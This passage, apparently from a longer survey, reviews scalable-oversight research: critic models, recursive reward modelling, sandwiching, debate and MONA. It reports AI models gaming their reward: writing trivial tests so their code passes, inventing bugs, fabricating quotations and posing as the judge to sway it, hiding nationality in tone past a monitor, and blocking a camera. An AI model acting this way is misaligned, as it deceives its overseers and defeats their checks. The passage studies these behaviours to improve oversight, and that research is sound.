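The idea depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT has to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. Its program checks whether the file's path starts with `/safedir`, and a hurried rater would probably approve this. The critic model points out that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. To confirm this, the rater only has to think of `/safedir-old`, which also starts with `/safedir`.

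However, confirming one flaw doesn't rule out others. One valid criticism can be enough to reject an answer, but an answer that nobody has criticised may still be wrong.

### Helpers that help judge the next helper

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds a larger plan on the same idea, for tasks that people can't judge unaided. In *recursive reward modelling*, people first train an agent, A₁, with ordinary feedback on a task they can judge. A₁ then helps them judge A₂'s work on a harder task, A₂ helps them judge A₃'s, and so on.

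Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading the whole book to give one rating would be slow and expensive, so helper models summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and people can train the helper models by rating their work too.

The plan assumes that judging is usually easier than doing. Leike and colleagues support this with an analogy from computer science. With known methods, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They accept that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question. They propose also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to judge than to produce. But in Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made the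 explanations for wrong answers more convincing, which makes this solution less reassuring.

The helpers also have to check every aspect of the novel that matters, because the next agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could divide up the judging and another could look for omissions.

They leave open whether small errors grow from one generation to the next. If they don't, the argument works like mathematical induction, with each trustworthy helper making it possible to train another. But if each step had an independent 5% chance of producing a bad helper, the first ten steps would all succeed only about 60% of the time.

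### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of the first step in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a language model to imitate human-written examples of two tasks, summarising particular aspects of a text and criticising such summaries. In one example, the text is a story whose narrator goes on adventures with a quiet king who turns out to be a Minecraft character. The summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the story is set in a video game.

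In the main experiment, raters listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept with a click, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, people writing honestly, and people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw.

Raters helped by a model found about 50% more flaws than raters working alone, in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for raters working alone, and gave these summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

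Raters could have listed more flaws simply because they accepted bad criticisms. The misleading summaries helped test this, because the people who wrote them had recorded their flaws and could also judge whether any other criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the summary's writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
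| Average number of valid critiques | 0.62 | 0.96 |

So the model did help the raters, and they weren't just clicking on everything. But they still missed more than half of the planted flaws, so training on their ratings would often reward a misleading summary. The task was also fairly easy and took people about ten minutes at most, and most of the additional flaws were minor.

### Flaws a model recognises but doesn't state

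A critic model is less useful if it can detect a bad answer but doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues looked for this gap by comparing two ways of choosing the better of two answers. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious ones. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out.

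The first method did better on summaries and a logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions, where a program did the judging. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. But the gap between the flaws they recognised and the flaws they stated did not appear to shrink.

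This doesn't prove that the model detected specific flaws and failed to report them. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might, for example, recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries tend to be poor without identifying what is wrong with this one. That wouldn't help a rater much. They also acknowledge that their approach assumes the model can put the problem into words, which is part of what makes eliciting its knowledge difficult.

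### Bugs caught and bugs invented

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that critiques computer code. Training a critic this way is difficult because a rater who doesn't know what is wrong with a program can't tell whether a critique has missed something.

The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. To ensure the bugs were hard to find, the contractors checked that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The contractors then compared and rated critiques of the altered code, and these ratings supplied the feedback for RLHF.

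The researchers tested the critic on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had noticed. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python also wrote critiques, spending about 50 minutes on each. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the model's more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% for natural ones. The critic also caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries.

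A person had already caught every one of the natural bugs, so they are a less demanding test than they sound and don't measure how well the critic finds natural bugs that people miss.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but included more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total:

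reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised

A larger c favours longer lists. McAleese and colleagues don't know which value would be best for training, because they would have to collect feedback and train a policy separately for each value to find out.

Contractors also edited reviews that the critic had drafted, often deleting its comments and less often adding their own. The edited reviews were about as thorough as the critic's and contained fewer invented bugs, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms.

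Both test sets contained only code with known bugs, but false alarms matter more when most of the code is good. Suppose 10 programs in 100 have a serious bug, and a critic finds 8 of them but also reports nonexistent bugs in 20 of the 90 good programs. A rater who believes every warning will reject 20 good programs and miss 2 bad ones, making 22 mistakes. A rater who works alone, finds only 4 of the bugs and raises no false alarms will make 6 mistakes.

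An experiment on ordinary training data better shows the critic's practical value. The researchers ran the critic on mostly non-code answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked people to recheck the answer, and in 24% of cases these reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

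This suggests that the critic can find mistakes that raters miss, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and the reviewers had just read an argument against those answers. About three quarters of the critic's warnings didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

### Tests against experts

Researchers can plant bugs to test whether a helper finds flaws that somebody already knows about. Overseers will also need help with questions nobody knows the answer to, and researchers can't score the helper's work on those.

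In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching* as a way to practice for this. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the model to do the task as well as they can without expert help, and experts check the work only at the end. If the participants do well, the same method might work where there are no experts.

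In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler version, with answer keys instead of experts. Participants chatted with an Anthropic model while answering questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, or from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

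| Correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, estimated | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who used the model did better than the model alone or people without it. Some learned to ask about each option in a separate conversation, which exposed inconsistencies. Others asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

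These figures come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group of five for doing better alone than the model, since sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which wouldn't be available to an overseer facing an unsolved problem. They became overconfident too, and when the group's combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

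A strategy with very little oversight can also produce good results. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while a model gets 60% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person alone will score 47.5%. If they answer what they know and copy the model otherwise, they will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. That is higher than either would score alone, even though the person never examines the model's reasoning.

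In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest that this strategy may explain some of the gains on MMLU. They re-analysed the data and found that people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the benefit will shrink as models learn what only people used to know.

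They then ran two studies of their own with GPT-4. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments helped when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second, people researched GPT-4's answers online, and one group also received its advice on how to check them. The advice gave no overall advantage either, and both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

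### When help makes raters worse

People rely too much on an AI helper when they accept its mistakes in cases they would have judged correctly on their own. What the helper shows them affects whether this happens.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked raters to check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of raters 71.3%. Giving those sentences to raters and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

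The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. Search results and quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on the uncertain sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did not lower it on those it had judged incorrectly. When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where it was right. Where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People and the fact-checker together reached 91.3% accuracy with quotations and majority voting.

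In a later round, raters from the same pool had become better at the task and were right 82.7% of the time without help. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made raters less accurate than having no help. A company that tested its helper only once could therefore keep using it after it had begun to make raters less accurate.

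These results are a warning about critique models, because a critique argues for a conclusion, which makes it more like the full output than the quotations. A critic might do less damage if it showed the rater the relevant passage, or an input that makes the program fail, and let the rater decide.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help from GPT-5-mini on a wider range of questions, focusing on those where it was least confident. The whole study had over 420 participants. When people saw the model's two likeliest answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, hardly better than GPT-5-mini's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was correct and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily have been chance. The improvement came mostly from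 people adopting good suggestions rather than catching bad ones. None of the participants were recruited as experts, and specialists might have caught more of the model's errors.

In the other kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, and people received those it was unsure about. This worked well for long reading passages but made no difference on three sets of questions about deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the smaller questions covered the gardening advice but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Leike and colleagues had warned about this kind of omission in 2018.

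### Critics with weaknesses of their own

Like any other policy, a critic trained on human ratings can learn to impress raters. If raters reward criticisms that sound expert and serious, an invented bug that is hard to disprove may score well. Saunders and colleagues concede that people may not be able to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a bad one.

The usual reply is that a critique is easier to check than the answer it criticises, because it makes a smaller claim. That is often true of code, where a rater can run the program on the input that supposedly breaks it. Planted bugs also help, because a critique that doesn't mention one has definitely missed something. They are less useful for identifying false alarms. The contractor who planted a bug can't be sure that a complaint about something else is wrong, because the program may contain other bugs.

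A critic may also share the policy's blind spots. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that an AI overseer may have hidden biases, or that a more powerful model may exploit it. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write and to criticise, so that the critic would know about any mistake the writer knew about, but such a critic is also likely to miss mistakes the writer doesn't know about. If a chatbot has wrongly learned that garlic in oil keeps for a month on the counter, a critic with the same training may well miss the error.

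A critic helps much less if it misses the same errors as the rater. If each misses 40% of errors independently, 16% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 40% do. A critic from another company, or one that consults a food-safety manual, would probably help more than a copy of the policy. Self-criticism may still help, because recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it, and the larger models in the 2022 study were better at criticising their own work. Saunders and colleagues didn't know whether this would continue if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning.

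A more intelligent critic won't help much if it has only the information the rater has. Given the same video of the robot hand, it also lacks information about depth. Given the same installation log, it can only make the rater more suspicious, which wasn't always enough in Lang and colleagues' model. A useful critic would need the positions of the hand and ball, or the commands the agent ran. The rater would then have to trust the critic's report unless it included evidence she could check herself.

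McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a policy trained with the critic's help would write better code, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They assumed that the code would improve if raters caught more bugs, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. Training would still reward any error that both the rater and the critic missed. One response is to keep training the critic alongside the policy, as Leike and colleagues suggested for their helpers, so that its training covers the policy's new mistakes. Somebody would still have to recognise those mistakes before the critic could learn to point them out.

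## Two models arguing before a judge

A critic that works for the rater can invent faults, and nobody in that arrangement gains by exposing them as false. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to create that incentive. Two copies of a model answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one copy's win is the other's loss. Human approval is still the reward, but a copy can now earn it by showing the judge what is wrong with the other's case.

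In the original proposal, each copy of the model chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. Most later experiments assign the two sides opposite answers, so one has to argue for something false. After training, a developer can use the model's first answer and skip the debate.

### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a game about a photograph of a cat that the judge can't see. Alice, the honest debater, says the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue that the animal is a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another lie to explain why it doesn't, and each new lie has to fit everything else in the picture. Eventually they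 disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge.

Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they report no formal results. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Debates can be short because they follow only one line of argument. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear other arguments, such as how good the beaches are. But if both sides always choose their strongest point, the outcome is evidence about the arguments they left out. In the same way, a novice who can't evaluate a move in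 the board game Go can let two strong programs play on and count the score at the end.

### What a perfect judge could check

Irving and colleagues make the idea more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. They replace the judge with H, a fast procedure that accepts or rejects a statement. Here q is the question, x is Alice's argument and y is Bob's reply:

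- judge alone: H(q) accepts
- one advocate: there is an x for which H(q, x) accepts
- two debaters: there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts

A judge alone can handle only problems she can solve quickly. With one advocate, she can also handle problems whose solutions she can check quickly, as with a sudoku. More rounds of debate extend the range further, and if the number of rounds can grow as a power of the question's length, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

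Counting primes shows how a weak judge can check a large calculation. Suppose Alice says how many primes are below one million and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

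This works because Bob can always find the wrong half. The theory assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only". *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research should focus on what models can learn, and notes that the results can tempt readers to conclude that people could supervise models that solve such problems.

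In the 2018 paper's one experiment, the debaters and the judge were all programs. The judge was a network that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could change its answer.

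### An exchange over a hidden story

Experiments with language mostly use a story that the debaters can read and the judge can't. In an invented example, a lighthouse keeper puts out her lamp, and the judge has to say why. Alice has to argue for the wrong answer, that the oil ran out. Bob argues for the right one, that the keeper wanted to keep a smugglers' boat from finding the harbour. A program marks every quotation that matches the story word for word.

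Alice quotes "There was barely a cupful of oil left." The mark shows that the line is genuine, so the judge leans towards Alice's answer. Bob replies that the shortage ended before the lamp went out, and quotes "By Friday two full drums stood under the stairs." Alice claims that the lamp went out on Thursday. Bob then quotes "On Saturday she saw the boat and turned down the flame." The judge has read three sentences of the story and can now decide.

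If Alice had argued alone, the judge would have had to think to ask whether more oil arrived. Without the marks, Alice could have made up a line about leaking drums, leaving the judge with two incompatible stories and no way to choose between them.

### Human judges and a single advocate

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compares debate with a baseline called *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single advocate who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. The paper describes consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, where people can't tell true answers from false ones and the system sometimes misleads them.

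The debaters and judges were 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. They used hard questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues later used for training. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. After every round, judges gave a probability for each answer. They lost a few points if they asked for another round.

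*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question but replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. After training and screening, 21 human judges made 953 judgements in the test phase. The study also tested AI judges.

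| Debaters | Judges | Debate | Single advocate | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debate between people also took fewer rounds than consultancy (2.7 versus 4.0) and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy four months into the project and the participants changed over time. The ten-point difference would arise by chance about 4 times in 100.

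In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, which a better debater would find. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge couldn't extract the key evidence from a dishonest advocate, and a better liar would make that harder. GPT-4's poor lying also helps explain why debate between its copies had no advantage over consultancy. When GPT-4 argued alone for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one.

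Khan and colleagues tested the effect of skill directly by selecting increasingly persuasive arguments. With a single advocate, selection made AI judges less accurate, because it improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. In debates, more persuasive models made the judges more accurate. This is the best evidence for debate as a remedy for feedback gaming, since the same pressure for approval that misled judges with a single advocate helped them in debates. But Khan and colleagues only selected among finished arguments and didn't train a model to win.

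### Why the hidden text matters

Most of debate's clearest successes come from tasks where the debaters quote from a document the judge lacks. The judge learns something new and certainly true from each verified quotation. In a mathematics problem, the judge already has the whole question but may still be unable to follow the solution. No program verifies the steps of reasoning, so the judge has to evaluate the debaters' claims as well.

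Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and equal or weaker models as judges. Debate beat a single advocate on all nine. It clearly beat a judge answering alone only on reading tasks where the judge couldn't see the article, and even there it was no better than giving the judge the article. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, its advantage over a judge answering alone was small or absent.

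Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the advocate is wrong half the time by design. A judge who always believed the AI would score 50% with this advocate, but 80% with an ordinary chatbot that was right 80% of the time. So beating consultancy doesn't show that debate would beat ordinary feedback.

They therefore also let the models choose which answer to defend. Judges found a single advocate equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When the advocate faced an opponent, judges accepted its wrong answers much less often and its right ones slightly less often. That would be a good trade if the verdicts were used to train the models, because accepting a wrong answer would reward the model for defending it.

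Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate can help even when nothing is hidden from the judge. One model solved programming or logic problems, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, with right and wrong solutions weighted equally. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions.

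The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds of argument made no difference, so a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit. These gains therefore support critique models as much as they support debate, at least for judging finished work.

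### A flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters can't always do what Bob did in the prime-counting game. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob knows that the claim is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice splits the range where the smaller factor could be into two halves and says that neither half contains a factor. One of them does, but to pick the correct half in round after round, Bob would have to find the factor, which no known method can do for a number of this size. If he guesses, his chance of picking correctly in all of the first 20 rounds is about one in a million.

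In this case, Bob could show the judge the quick test instead. An argument about a drug's safety or a company's accounts may have no such shortcut. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller ones, of which only one is false, and neither side can work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites a December 2020 post about it. If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody finds a flaw, false arguments that are complicated enough will win. If she distrusts all complicated arguments, she will reject true ones as well.

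One response is to limit how much work the honest side has to do. The 2018 theory assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover systems that behave partly at random, which the original protocol for simulations did not. This helps an honest debater who has a manageable argument of their own, but Bob's difficulty is that he can't find the error in Alice's argument.

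*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses that difficulty more directly. Bob estimates how likely each statement is to be true, instead of having to pick out the false one. Suppose Alice makes 1,000 statements, exactly one of them false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can give each a 99.9% chance of being true. He is off by only 0.1 percentage points on the 999 true statements, yet his estimates together imply that one of the 1,000 is false, which is enough to reject Alice's conclusion. Alice can't easily exploit his error on the false statement, because she can't identify it either. If she repeats the trick on one of the statements, Bob's estimate will be off by at most one in a million.

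These protocols are mathematical results about idealised debaters, and experiments so far provide little evidence about the problem they address. Michael and colleagues classed only 4% of the debates that judges got wrong as hard to follow. But their debaters argued about short stories, which they could search for the decisive line, so a dishonest debater had little chance to hide a flaw from an equally capable opponent.

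### Training models to win

Kenton and colleagues (2026) also tested debate as a form of training in the mathematics experiment where a policy learned to exploit a weaker Gemini judge. They trained one model both to write solutions and to criticise them. The judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was 1 − r.

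On new problems, the critic raised peak accuracy by about two points, to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap to training directly on correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer than without a critic. This matters because developers can't see when accuracy peaks on a task without an answer key, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also suppressed the solver's crudest trick, which was to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. When trained alone, the solver did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Kenton and colleagues didn't see this behaviour late in the debate runs.

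But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured, and soon won almost every time. A limit of 150 words or fewer stopped this, but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because its reward came only from votes against the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution, and these easily swayed the judge even though it could check them against the solution. A quotation checker like the one in the reading experiments would have exposed the made-up quotations.

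Kenton and colleagues conclude that models trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. In similar work by Wells and colleagues, as they describe it, the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Because the reward is zero-sum, neither side has an incentive to let the other's tricks pass, but both have an incentive to find tricks that work on the judge.

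### People judging current models

The judges in these training experiments were AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges again, with debaters from a much newer model. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, both about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither had a hidden text to quote from.

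Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one case before and after reading the arguments. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
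| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

So people can still gain from debates between current models without any hidden text. The 16-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less impressive than it sounds because accuracy reached only 57.6%, not far above guessing between two options. The people in the debate condition also started below 50%, which left them more room to improve than those who heard a single advocate. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

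The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved, Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, and in most settings debate helped AI judges far less than it helped people. This may be partly because some of them already knew most of the answers. In panels of identical AI judges, those in the minority also gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even when the correct judges had been more confident.

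Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe what they want to hear, and suggested using several judges. The group vote supports that suggestion, but more judges won't help if an argument appeals to a weakness that most of them share. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether debaters can gain an advantage through rhetoric aimed at such weaknesses, and points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it. The Claude debaters hadn't trained against their human judges, so they couldn't learn which rhetoric worked. Training on people's verdicts would let them learn this, and none of these experiments tested whether debate would still help the judges after such training.

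## Changing when people give their approval

Critics and debates give people more information to use when they judge. Other methods change when people judge, so that a system gains less by shaping what they see. An overseer can rate an action before she knows its results or wait until she has seen them.

In 2014, Paul Christiano, who later worked on the backflip experiment, proposed *approval-directed* agents. Before each step, such an agent predicts how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she had a few hours to think about it, then takes the one it predicts she would rate highest. It doesn't try to change what she approves of. In chess, it would play moves that its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones that she wouldn't understand. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage than they would in an agent that pursues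 a goal. If the overseer were careless, the agent would do careless work, but an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against her and hide it.

### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a that, in situation s, has the highest value of:

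r(s, a) + expected total of later rewards

An early action can therefore earn credit for something that happens much later. This is how a system learns to plan, but also how it learns tricks that take several steps. MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

A(s, a) is her forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, and she makes it without seeing what the action leads to. Training makes the action more or less likely according to this sum. It treats each action separately, so a high reward at a later step does not reinforce the earlier steps that made it possible.

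The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the AI must take at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. The overseer doesn't have to recognise an odd action as the first step of a hack, because she has no reason to score it highly unless she can see how it would help with the task.

### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was mainly the share of those tests it passed, and this score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

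The table shows why the two methods differ. The pass rates are invented, and the totals leave out smaller terms for format and a penalty for long programs.

| Tests the model writes | Score for the tests | Own tests passed | Credit for writing them, ordinary training | Credit for writing them, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 60% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 100% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

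After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model answered a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Ordinary training produced higher scores on the model's own tests, but MONA produced programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.

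MONA stopped training from favouring easy tests here, but it didn't discourage them, since the scorer rated them as highly as harder ones. The result therefore also depends on how the model wrote tests before training. The set-up was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer. Otherwise it was too good at these problems to improve much.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers generated the applications so that the "right" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The right decision matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. The model earned 1 point for a right decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so if it ignored nationality it could average at most 0.7 −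 0.3 = 0.4.

The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the ordinarily trained one scored higher. A monitor looked for references to nationality but found almost none in either model's summaries, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. The ordinary model had conveyed nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the model wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income".

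Farquhar and colleagues present this as a model learning to evade a monitor, but one of their mistakes casts doubt on that. In one run, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid the nationality in the tone. They think the model tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can teach a model to pass itself hidden signals, but not that the monitor caused the model to hide them.

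The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is closer to the case of the grasping robot. An agent on a small grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, so it can collect about twice the intended reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues varied the training horizon, which is how many moves ahead rewards counted. The agent didn't learn to block the camera with a horizon of one move, as in MONA, but it did with a longer horizon. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a preprint that reran the experiment, reports cheating in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA.

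Further training with MONA also corrected an agent that had learned to always block the camera, teaching it to push in one box as intended.

These results depend on unusually good approval. The researchers calculated it from a policy that already did the task perfectly and as intended, which a real overseer wouldn't have. Adding random errors to the approval made the agent less reliable, although it could still do well if training looked a few more moves ahead. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the best run with a learned model of approval showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. The preprint attributes the low rate to too little training.

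Farquhar and colleagues tried a fourth experiment, in which two agents could collude in auctions. It was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce stable collusion, so MONA had nothing to prevent.

### Approval that depends on results

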